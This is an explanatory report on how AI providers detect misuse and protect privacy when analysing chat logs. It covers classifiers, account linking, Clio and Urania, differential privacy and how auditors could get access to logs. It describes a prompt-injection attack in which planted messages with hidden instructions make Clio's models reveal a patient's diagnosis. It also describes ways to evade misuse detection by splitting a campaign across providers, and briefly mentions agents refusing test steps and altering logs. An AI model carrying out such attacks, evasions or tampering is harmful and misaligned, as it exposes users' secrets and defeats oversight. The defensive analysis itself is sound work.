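Published detectors are less accurate than this one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity as the model works. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful excerpts when set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. At a 5% error rate, there would be about 5 million false alarms among 100 million accounts. These results apply only roughly to accounts, because the researchers scored excerpts of an agent's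 work instead of whole accounts. A provider could also choose a stricter setting, which would raise fewer false alarms but miss more misuse.

Providers can do much better by checking flagged accounts a second time or by judging linked accounts together. The table compares these approaches for the imaginary service. In the last row, every account belongs to a group of 20 with a shared payment method, the 1,000 bad accounts fill 50 of these groups, and the provider reviews any group with at least three flags.

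| Method | True hits | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 99% detection and 0.1% false alarms | 990 accounts | About 100,000 accounts | 1% |
| Detector with 93.1% detection and 5% false alarms | 931 accounts | About 5 million accounts | 0.02% |
| First detector, then a second check with 90% detection and 1% false alarms | 891 accounts | About 1,000 accounts | 47% |
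| First detector, applied to groups of 20 linked accounts | 50 groups | About 6 groups | 90% |

Linking works so well here because three false alarms rarely fall in the same group of 20 by chance. But the figures in the last two rows hold only if errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. For example, a security company's staff may spend all day probing clients' networks with permission. They would trip the first and second filters on many accounts that share a payment card, and would look much like a campaign. A human reviewer can resolve such a case by finding out who the customer is.

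### When accounts cannot be linked

Attackers who keep their accounts separate remove most of this advantage, since the provider's logs could look the same whether the requests came from strangers or from one person who plans to combine the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that analyzing the requests more skillfully cannot solve this problem, because the logs don't show what happens to the answers after they leave the service.

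Their proof allows for one favourable case, in which ordinary users who make similar requests usually return under accounts that the provider recognises, so an attacker who keeps appearing under new ones stands out. The provider loses this advantage if many ordinary users are also new, or if the attacker can keep trying and learn from what the provider blocks.

The researchers also tested ten defences on 91 harmful tasks, mixed with 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. They required each defence to block no more than 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many ordinary users. On types of task that were new to the defences, the attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

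Sun and colleagues assume a worst case, in which some accounts leave no usable link. But the companies in Anthropic's February report shared payment methods and left identifying metadata in their requests, even though they had strong reasons to hide. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts. Anthropic already requires some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans those who don't. Such checks also burden honest users, who may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

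### Campaigns that cross providers

Even a provider that correctly links all the accounts on its own service sees only what happens there. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies to its human staff, and a third model to make profile pictures. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and gave up when the model's safeguards hindered the attempt. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

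Splitting a campaign across providers can keep it below each one's threshold for opening a case. If three companies each open a case after five warning signs, an attacker who leaves four at each company leaves twelve in total, and no company opens a case.

Downloaded models leave even less evidence. The attack that Brown and colleagues built used gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, as the planner. A provider whose stronger model did the separate jobs would have records of those jobs but not of the plan that connected them.

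Companies can recover some of this by sharing what they find. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI developers and cloud companies, and its September report lists domain names and a network address from the dating-app operation for others to check against their own logs. Sharing helps when at least part of a campaign runs on a service that keeps records. If attackers run every model themselves, no AI provider has logs to share, and investigators have to start from what reaches the victims, such as a phishing email or a fake dating profile.

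## How providers analyse logs without reading them

Rating distorted judgement, counting emotional conversations and searching for linked accounts all involve reading an enormous amount of text. A service with 100 million conversations a day can't hire enough people to read them, and many users would object if it did. Providers therefore have AI models do most of the reading.

The best documented tool for this is Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which Sharma and colleagues used. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the design, which has changed little since.

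### From a conversation to a label

An analyst first writes questions for a model to answer about every conversation, such as "what task is the user working on?" The table shows this process for the imaginary conversation in which a user asks a chatbot at 1:52 a.m. whether to skip Sunday lunch with a sister.

| Step | What happens | The example |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Software picks conversations at random. | The conversation is one of a million picked. |
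| Answer | A small model reads each conversation and answers the analyst's questions, leaving out names and other identifying details. | "The user wants help declining a family invitation." |
| Group | Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings. | The answer joins 1,400 others about turning down invitations. |
| Drop | Software discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. | The group is large enough to keep. |
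| Label | A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and short description. | "Help users decline social invitations" |
| Check | A model rates how private each label is and removes any group whose label gives too much away. | The label passes. |
| Show | The analyst sees labels and counts. | The analyst sees the title and the number 1,400. |

Multiple-choice answers need no grouping, so the software just counts them. It can also measure some things, such as the number of messages, without a model. When there are thousands of groups, a model sorts them into broader categories for the analyst to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

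The method's main attraction is that the analyst doesn't have to list the possible topics in advance, but the analyst still has to decide what to ask about. In the example, the analyst never learns that the user finds the chatbot easier to talk to than other people. If the analyst had included a question about how users compare the chatbot with people they know, the same conversation would have been put in a different group.

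The sampling method also affects the results. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled from all of Claude's replies, which made long conversations more likely to appear, and sometimes from all conversations, which gave long and short ones the same chance. A harm that develops over a hundred messages will look more common in the first kind of sample.

### The 2024 tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested each step by hand. The model summarised 96% of 200 conversations accurately, and its usual mistake was to leave out some of the topics in a long conversation. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in each group did not clearly belong there.

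To test the whole process, Clio's developers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was lower, at 84%, on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because Claude tended to avoid writing harmful content, which made some of the test conversations poor.

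They also used a model to check 5,000 real conversations for private information. The model found it in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group labels.

Analysts have since asked harder questions, such as whether Claude pushed back or how the user felt. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 tests covered only questions about a conversation's topic, so their accuracy figures don't support judgements about behaviour or emotion. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of distorted judgement therefore needed a separate check.

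### Errors in the labels

The appendix, published in August 2026, also describes several ways the results can mislead. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't contain one. In Anthropic's example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. The model labels someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that readers prefer to sit still.

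The same error is more serious when the question is about harm. If a researcher asks a model what Claude did wrong in each of 250,000 conversations, the model will report 250,000 faults, even if Claude behaved well in nearly all of them. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first use a separate classifier to pick out the conversations worth asking about.

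The labels also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations. Under the model's instructions for writing them, labels that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This helps analysts notice real problems, but ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may be labelled "overconfidence". A label often fits the most worrying conversations in its group better than the typical ones.

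Sharma and colleagues avoided the first problem by including "none" in their rating scale. The second is more likely to affect their accounts of what happened in particular groups of conversations, because those accounts relied on summaries written by a model.

Small differences in how the model describes conversations can change the size of a group. If it describes some as "setting boundaries with family" and others as "avoiding relatives", the software may split one topic in two. Anthropic says two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Suppose 900 conversations about difficult relatives are split into groups of 600 and 300 one month, and into two groups of 450 the next. An analyst who followed only the first group would report a 25% fall, even though the total had not changed. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is, and open-ended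 groups for understanding what each category contains.

Each conversation can belong to only one group per question, although about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If the user in the example then spent an hour on a spreadsheet, the lunch with the sister might not appear in the results. Anthropic also merges groups that are too small to release, so a group may combine unrelated activities.

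Analysts cannot check for some errors because the conversations are hidden from them. During its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic removed all the answers to a question asked by a group at Oxford because it "strongly suspected" that poor phrasing had made the labels misleading. Someone able to read twenty of the conversations could probably have confirmed or ruled this out in minutes.

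The pilot's researchers could first try their questions on WildChat, where anyone can read the conversations and compare them with the labels. This catches some bad questions, but Anthropic notes that public collections lean toward casual use, so a question that works on WildChat may still fail on Claude's traffic.

### Classifiers, scanners and human readers

A provider that knows which harm it is looking for can train a classifier to score every conversation for that harm. Classifiers are better for counting harms than open-ended groups, but they miss harms that nobody has defined.

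Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

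Evaluators who study AI agents use similar tools on transcripts of tests. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, call any automated search for a pattern a scanner. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts from a set of hacking exercises to find out why models had done unexpectedly badly, and found agents declining key steps, often because the steps were "too dangerous".

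They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but when the researchers read more transcripts, they saw that models also refused in many other words, so they needed a scanner based on a language model. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a sample by hand before building any scanner, and checking its results against human judgement. They could do both because the transcripts came from tests. An analyst using Insights can't read the conversations, so might have accepted the keyword search's results.

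A small number of authorised staff at Anthropic read users' conversations that may break the company's rules. Anthropic does not ban accounts based only on Clio's groups.

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group sizes or the privacy check on labels, and authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. In one such investigation, Clio grouped together a large number of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated, and banned them. Researchers who use Insights get the version with the protections on.

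### Minimum group sizes and subtraction

The minimum group size is an important protection because a label that describes thousands of people reveals little about any one of them. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a goal of having no group with fewer than 1,000 users. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially following a privacy audit in 2026.

Hiding a small number doesn't always keep it secret. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The number with high frustration is too small to publish, but anyone can work it out:

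100 − 70 − 29 = 1

Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something sensitive about an identifiable person or small group. It usually won't, because nobody knows whose conversation it was.

Subtracting one published count from another is more dangerous when someone has outside knowledge. Suppose a provider reports that 412 current employees of a company have asked the provider's chatbot about personal debt. The day after one employee leaves, it updates the figure to 411, with no other changes. A colleague who knows who left can work out that this person asked about debt. A minimum group size of 50 would not have prevented this, because both figures are far above 50.

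### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results, so that nobody can tell whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. An analysis M is differentially private if, for any two sets of data x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

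Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε is 0.04, one record can change a probability by at most about 4%. If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7, and if ε is 10, it is a factor of 22,000, which guarantees very little. Each further result from the same data adds to the total ε, so ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of 1.

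For a simple count, the average size of the noise is about k/ε, where k is the most that one person can change the count. The table shows the effect when ε is 1.

| What each person may contribute | Average noise | Error in a count of 50 | Error in a count of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | About 1 | 2% | 0.01% |
| Up to 100 conversations | About 100 | 200% | 1% |

When each person contributes one conversation, removing someone lowers the count by at most 1, and a little noise can hide the change. If one person may contribute 100 conversations, the noise must be large enough to hide a drop of 100. Noise that large obscures a count of 50 but hardly affects a count of 10,000.

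A provider could keep the noise small by using only one conversation from each person, but that would discard most of the records of the heaviest users, who matter most in a study of dependency. It could instead protect each conversation separately and accept a weaker guarantee for people who have many. With an ε of 1 per conversation, the guarantee for someone with 100 conversations could be as weak as an ε of 100, which is practically no protection.

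### Google's Urania

Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania, a differentially private counterpart to Clio, to protect individual conversations. Urania adds noise when it locates the centres of groups of conversations and again when it measures the groups' sizes, and it drops groups that appear too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining group. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword totals.

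Another model writes the label from the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations. A phone number typed by a user could not reach the label, because the model can choose only words on the list.

The stronger this protection is, the more topics the analysis misses. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its results with those of a simplified Clio. Urania covered 72% of the simplified Clio's topics with the weakest privacy setting they tried and 8% with the strongest, while the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Rarer topics are likely to be missed most often, although the researchers could not tell which ones had disappeared. The remaining labels were no worse, since a model asked to compare them with the simplified Clio's chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time.

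Larger samples help because the noise in a count does not grow with the number of people. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They sorted the conversations into about 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, without looking at any images or prompts. As an extra precaution, they dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The study shows that strong privacy can be practical for describing popular uses, such as viral trends, but it did not test whether Urania can find a rare harm.

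A newer Google design, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), works better when analysts know their questions in advance. It uses models to sort conversations into detailed categories, then releases a table of artificial records that preserves the relationships between the categories. The table can show, for example, which kinds of request are most common for each topic. On WildChat, SHIP's table could be used to correctly answer 53% to 63% of a set of factual questions, compared with 6% to 7% for Urania's output. The comparison favours SHIP because Urania is meant for open-ended exploration.

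SHIP did badly when Chen and colleagues asked it for the order of topics in each conversation. It recovered short sequences but lost most of the long ones, because few conversations follow exactly the same path. A researcher would have the same difficulty measuring how often a conversation moves from homework to loneliness to thoughts of self-harm.

Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but it doesn't stop the provider from looking at the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that processes the data inside secure hardware, so the provider sees only differentially private totals. Outsiders can verify this without the provider's cooperation.

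### Stealing a secret from a summary

Clio has no mathematical guarantee of this kind. Tamkin and colleagues thought one would be hard to apply to written descriptions, so they relied on a series of imperfect protections. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could get past all of them at once. The test used the researchers' own copy of Clio and 100 invented patients.

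The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker writes a message with the same details so that the software will group it with the patient's conversation. Hidden instructions in the message tell the first model to copy the text without rephrasing it, and tell the labelling model to name the patient's disease. The attacker sends 49 copies, one fewer than the minimum group size of 50. If the patient's conversation joins them, the group is just large enough to keep, and its label may reveal the disease.

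When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models and the data included 1,000 other conversations, the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases. Guessing from the age, gender and symptom was right in 22%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only after finding a matching label, answered in 17% of cases and was always right. When the copy ran on the open Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered in 65% of cases, and 98% of those answers were right.

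The attack was less effective with more data. When Claude models ran Clio and the data included 100,000 other conversations, even an attacker who knew five symptoms learned the disease of only 2% of the patients, but those answers were all correct.

Across all the models tested, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 labels that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. A similar check had been 98% accurate in the 2024 tests, where the private details included names and addresses. This time, the model classed ages, genders and symptoms as too general to identify anyone.

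Anthropic considers an attack with planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know when researchers were sampling conversations or what they were studying. Random sampling is an even bigger obstacle. If a study samples one conversation in 400, the attacker has to plant nearly 20,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's conversation still has only a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled.

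Annamalai and colleagues reply that attackers already send Claude millions of messages, and that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. Both would make it easier to plant the conversations but would not put the patient's conversation in the sample, so one chosen person is fairly safe. An attacker who targeted thousands of people and didn't mind whose secrets came out would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues have not tested this.

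The researchers also tried the attack on Urania. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's accuracy fell from 100% to 48% when ε was 25, and to 65% when ε was 50. Both settings give very weak privacy protection, so Urania should do better in normal use. Kairouz works at Google and helped design Urania, but the weaknesses found in Clio do not depend on the comparison with Urania.

### What the protections hide

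The features that protect ordinary users also hide small campaigns. Suppose one person uses 30 accounts to hold 300 conversations on a day when the service handles 100 million. A random sample of 250,000 would probably contain one of them or none. Even if all 300 were in the sample, a minimum of 50 accounts per group would remove them unless they were placed in a larger group, and that group's label would mostly describe other people's conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, however serious. A campaign with thousands of accounts, like the ones that copied Claude's answers, is more likely to show up.

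Sampling also hides changes in one person's behaviour. If someone talks to a chatbot on ninety consecutive nights and a study samples one conversation in 400, there is about an 80% chance that none of the ninety appears and only a 2% chance that two or more do. Anthropic also draws a new sample for each study, which makes it hard to identify people by combining studies but also prevents researchers from following the same users from one study to the next.

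A provider could measure such changes without showing anyone an individual's history. Software inside the secure system could link each account's records, check whether its late-night use had doubled since August, and release only the number of accounts where it had. Each person would change that number by at most 1, however many conversations they had, so adding a little random noise to it would be enough to protect them. Phang and colleagues linked ChatGPT accounts in a similar way. Anthropic says it would reconsider the privacy risks before supporting research that follows users over time.

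Small campaigns are harder to study this way, because an analysis that hides every group of 30 accounts also hides a campaign run from 30 accounts. To catch such campaigns, a provider has to let someone examine the accounts, as Anthropic's safety staff do.

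## What data an audit would need

An auditor should start with one harm and request the fewest records that could reveal it. For example, an auditor counting the fake reviews a chatbot writes doesn't need to know which people use it late at night.

### From each harm to its records

| Harm | Unit of analysis | Fields | Time span | Message text? | Least intrusive access that would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
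| Manipulation | One conversation, and what the user does next | Messages, model version, system prompt, user feedback, later conversations on the same subject | The whole conversation and a few weeks after it | Yes, but software can do most of the reading | The company runs the auditor's classifier, and the auditor checks it on conversations from users who agree |
| Dependency | One account over time | Times, session lengths, experiment group, model version, outages | Several months, starting before any change under study | Not for rising use, but yes for lost human contact and handed-over decisions | The company runs the auditor's query on user-level records and releases only totals, and the auditor surveys users who agree |
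| Aggregate misuse | All use of a service in one period | Number of requests of each kind, number of accounts, tool calls | A few weeks, repeated later | Only so that software can sort the requests | Published totals with a full account of the method |
| Slow misuse campaign | A group of linked accounts | Payment and network links, times, messages, safety scores, bans | Many months, including accounts since banned | Yes, and a person has to read some of it | On-site review of suspected cases |

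No single extract from the logs would work for all four harms. A random sample of conversations works for manipulation and for counting aggregate misuse, but it breaks up each account's history. A random sample of 1% of accounts, with all their activity, would preserve those histories and so suit a study of dependency. It would still have about a 74% chance of missing every account in a 30-account campaign.

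### What every request needs

For any harm, an auditor needs to know the total amount of use. If a company finds 500 conversations about self-harm in May and 1,000 in June, the problem may have doubled or the service may have twice as many users. The company should give totals for messages, conversations and accounts, because the rate per message can fall while the share of users affected rises.

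The auditor also has to know how the company chose its sample. Suppose safety filters flag 1% of conversations, and the company supplies 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 others. The auditor finds harm in 300 of the flagged conversations and one of the others, which is 15% of the whole sample. Correcting for how rare flagged conversations are gives a rate of 0.4% across the service.

Each account needs a code that stays the same throughout the study. If the company issued new codes every month, someone who had used a chatbot heavily for six months would look like six people who had each used it for one month. Using different codes for each study makes it harder to identify someone by combining the results of two studies.

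Records should show which model version each user had and which experiment group they were in. Brundage and colleagues warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes how a product behaves without changing the model, for instance by editing the system prompt, adding memory or sending some users' requests to another model at certain times of day. An auditor unaware of such a change might blame the users for its effects.

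Safety flags are useful to an auditor only with a record of what the company did in response. With both, an auditor could see, for example, that the company did not intervene after 377 flags. The data should also include banned accounts, because excluding them would remove much of the misuse.

Finally, the company has to tell the auditor about any changes it makes during the study, including changes to its filters. Raising the score at which a filter flags a message can halve the number of flags without making anyone safer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

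### What published proposals leave out

Strauss and colleagues suggested in 2025 that companies share usage records the way financial markets share trading data. For high-risk applications, a company would provide three data feeds: event logs protected by differential privacy, traces of the system's operations, and manifests listing each model's version, training methods and known limitations. Researchers could then connect a change in behaviour to the model that produced it. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could compel disclosure. The law would protect companies that share data, as it protects US banks that report suspicious transactions in good faith.

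The proposal does not mention experiment groups or enforcement decisions. It also does not specify whether the event logs would keep a stable code for each account. Without that code, nobody could use the logs to study dependency. Strauss and colleagues note that models on private servers carry their own risks, as do products built on a developer's API, the interface other companies use to send requests to its model. They do not explain how the feeds would cover these models or products.

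*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, lists 37 kinds of information that a company might open to an auditor, from model weights to board minutes and casual conversations with staff. Its one line on system logs describes them as records of "events, operations, and state changes". No entry mentions users' conversations or an individual user's history, even though the paper includes addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. The paper is stronger on how to catch a company that hides information. Auditors would pick logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and count it against the company if it refused a request without explaining why.

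Nicholas proposes three ways to get usage data. Users could donate their chat histories, companies could publish reports on how people use their products, or companies could give researchers direct access to logs. Donated histories can reveal dependency among volunteers. Company reports could measure aggregate misuse, and Nicholas suggests that outside experts should help choose the questions. If someone fell ill after following a chatbot's medical advice, health officials might want to know how many others had asked about the same disease. The company could count those users but might not know which were ill, which were curious and which were testing the chatbot after reading the news.

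Nicholas excludes information about users, including account identifiers, because it could reveal who they are. Direct access without that information would not show how one person's use changed or which accounts belonged together. Donated records can't fill the second gap, because people running a misuse campaign are unlikely to volunteer theirs. The proposal also doesn't cover business services, hosting companies or downloadable models.

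### Four ways to arrange access

| Form of access | What the auditor can verify independently | What the auditor has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Whether the figures are consistent with each other and with outside data | The sample, the classifications and what the company left out |
| Queries run by the company | That the question and the method suit the harm | That the company ran the query correctly on all the relevant records |
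| Secure room | The calculations, and whether the labels match the conversations | That the company loaded complete and unaltered records |
| On-site access | Where a figure came from, by following it back to the original system and questioning staff | That no relevant system is missing from view |

Published totals reveal the least about individuals but are the hardest to check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists in *Science at the Frontier* and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. All three authors work for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. Critics quoted in a Chinese news report, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), objected that software had classified the messages without anyone reading them, so no person could check the results.

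Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's totals with data from another source. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* used a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by 73,852 people in the United States. Health was the main subject of one in ten conversations. If OpenAI reported a very different share for American users, researchers would have reason to ask why, though the difference might only mean that people who volunteer their conversations use ChatGPT differently.

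Auditors have more control when they can write queries for the company to run. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else* describes a system in which the company supplies fake records with the same layout as the real ones. The auditor writes and tests code on the fake records, then submits it. If the company approves it, the code runs on the real records and the auditor receives only the answer.

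The auditor's code may still rely on the company's own model to rate conversations. That model could miss the same problems when it grades a conversation as when it takes part in one. Adding more graders of the same kind helps less than it seems. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent opinions n graders are worth when their misses have a correlation of ρ:

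n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between graders' errors (ρ) is 0.5, ten graders provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of graders provides more than two would. An auditor should therefore be able to use a model from another developer as a grader and check some of its ratings by hand.

A secure room would let auditors check conversations by hand. OpenMined describes US government data centres where approved researchers leave their electronics outside, work on a secure computer, and receive their results only after staff have reviewed them. An auditor working this way could read a hundred conversations that a classifier had labelled harmless and see whether the labels were right. The value of these checks would still depend on the quality of the records in the room.

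On-site access lets the auditor look for records that the company did not think to provide, but it is expensive. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit done mostly through an API over a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that a deeper one lasting months costs $1 million or more.

Readers of an audit also need to know what the auditor was free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. METR saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the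 missing material. Neither review was about how people use Claude, but the second review's terms would suit an audit of logs well, because readers could tell when a company had removed something important.

None of these arrangements shows what happens to people after they close the chat, but outside records can help. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) linked donated ChatGPT histories to 712,930 submissions by people doing paid research studies online. In a survey, one in eight workers said they had ever used AI on a study. Both sets of records were needed to find that 68% of the weekly ChatGPT users in the linked data had done so, though in only 1% of submissions.

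Linking an AI company's logs to medical records would be harder, because the company and the hospital may not trust each other with their data. OpenMined suggests using a secure enclave, a chip that can prove which program it is running. Each side could encrypt its records so that only the chip could open them, and could veto any use it had not approved. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested OpenMined's software with such hardware, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in public use.

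### Records that are missing

Even an auditor with full access to the logs may find that the records they need have been deleted. Suppose a company deletes records after 30 days and agrees on terms with an auditor 60 days after launching a new feature. By then it has deleted everything from before the launch and the first month after it, so the auditor can't compare records from before and after the launch. The company could store each account's weekly hours of use before deleting its conversations, although privacy law may limit how long it can keep even these.

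Some records, such as those of zero-retention customers and people who run downloaded models, never reach the developer's logs or stay there only briefly. Strauss and colleagues criticized Clio for leaving out business customers who used Claude through its API. They also found little or no published research on how well such customers apply their own safeguards.

These gaps can make a rate that looks precise very uncertain. If the logs cover 80% of conversations and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to just over 20%, depending on the unlogged conversations. The true rate is very unlikely to be near 20%, but the logs cannot rule it out. Checking 3,000 randomly chosen unlogged conversations and finding no harm would lower the upper limit to about 0.1%. If the developer keeps no records of these conversations, the auditor would have to get the sample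 from the developer's customers or limit the finding to logged conversations.

A record can be authentic but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a project that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because the saved copies might have contained only part of the page. In 74 of the 82, the copy was exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the software could read. A digital signature would prove that nobody had altered those copies, but not that they were complete. An export that cut off every conversation after 100 messages would likewise hide distortions that develop late in a conversation.

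Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state whether the software finished collecting it, what population it came from, and what the collector excluded and why. An auditor can test such statements by opening 50 accounts, using them in known ways and looking for them in the data. If the company had lost a random 10% of accounts, the auditor would have only a 0.5% chance of finding all 50. The test would not catch a company that recognised the auditor's accounts and made sure to include them.

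### Records that someone could alter

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have changed it without detection. An agent's description of what it did gets 0. Logs under the provider's control get 1, because the provider can change them but the agent, in principle, can't. An agent with enough access may still be able to change them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Grade 2 requires a log that reveals later tampering, and grade 3 requires protection against entries that are false when first recorded.

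A tamper-evident log, which can earn grade 2, depends on hashes. A hash is a short code, calculated by software from a record, that changes completely if one letter of the record changes. The software builds a structure called a Merkle tree by combining the hashes of two records into a new hash, combining that with the hash of another pair, and continuing until a single "root" hash represents the entire log.

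The company then sends the root hash to an outsider, perhaps once a day. The outsider learns nothing about the conversations, but if anyone later edits or deletes an entry, the log will no longer produce the same root. To prove that one record was in the log, the company reveals only that record and the hashes that connect it to the root. For 80 million records that takes about 27 hashes, and doubling the log adds one more. *Right to History* (2026) cites a system that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million records, and notes that similar logs already protect the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

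A company can keep the hashes in a Merkle tree after deleting the conversations, so it can still follow a deletion schedule. But auditors cannot use the tree to check whether an entry was true when the company made it, or whether the company logged everything, because an unrecorded conversation has no hash.

Secure hardware can help prevent false log entries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running an AI grant reviewer inside such hardware, which would sign a record of each decision. Anyone with the record and a list of the approved software could confirm that the approved model and prompt were used, that the application was the one submitted, and that nobody had edited the verdict. Doing this for every conversation on a large chatbot service would be much harder. Brundage and colleagues reserve tamper-evident logging across a company's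 systems for their highest level of audit, which they thought might be possible in late 2027 if major investment began soon.

### One request from start to finish

In the imaginary chatbot app described earlier, the chatbot has a long memory of past chats for users in group B but not for those in group A. Suppose the company randomly assigned 200,000 accounts to each group on 1 September. An auditor wants to know whether the long memory made users more dependent on the chatbot.

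The auditor asks for daily records from 1 July to 30 November for all 400,000 accounts, including accounts that users closed or the company banned. Each record gives the account's code and group, the minutes of use that day, the minutes of use between midnight and 5 a.m., the model version, and any safety flags and resulting action. The company also provides a dated list of outages and product changes. None of this includes message text. Ideally, the company gave an outsider a root hash of the two lists of accounts on 1 September, so that it could not move accounts between groups unnoticed after seeing the results.

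Before running any query, the auditor defines a sharp rise in use as at least five hours of late-night use a week in November and at least double the account's average for July and August. The auditor then compares the two groups by the share of accounts with a sharp rise. People stay in their original group even if they turned the memory off or stopped using the app, because leaving out those who quit could create a difference between the groups that the memory did not cause. The auditor also checks that the two groups behaved alike in July and August, since a large difference then would suggest that the assignment was not random.

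To protect privacy, the company runs the auditor's code inside its own system and releases only the number of accounts with a sharp rise in each group. Adding random noise with an ε of 1 would typically shift each number by about 1. The company deletes the study codes when the audit ends.

Suppose the query returns 1,000 accounts with a sharp rise in late-night use in group A (0.50%) and 1,300 in group B (0.65%). The difference is 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.20. If the company gave the long memory to ten million similar users, about 15,000 more of them would have such a rise.

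This would be good evidence that the long memory increased heavy use, but people may use a product more because it has become more helpful. The auditor also needs a survey. The company invites randomly chosen users from both groups to answer the questions about emotional dependence that Fang and colleagues used, and asks permission to link the answers to their usage records. The auditor could invite extra people who were heavy users in July and August, and adjust the averages to correct for their larger share of the sample. Choosing people by their use in November would be a mistake, because the long memory may have affected who was a heavy user by then.

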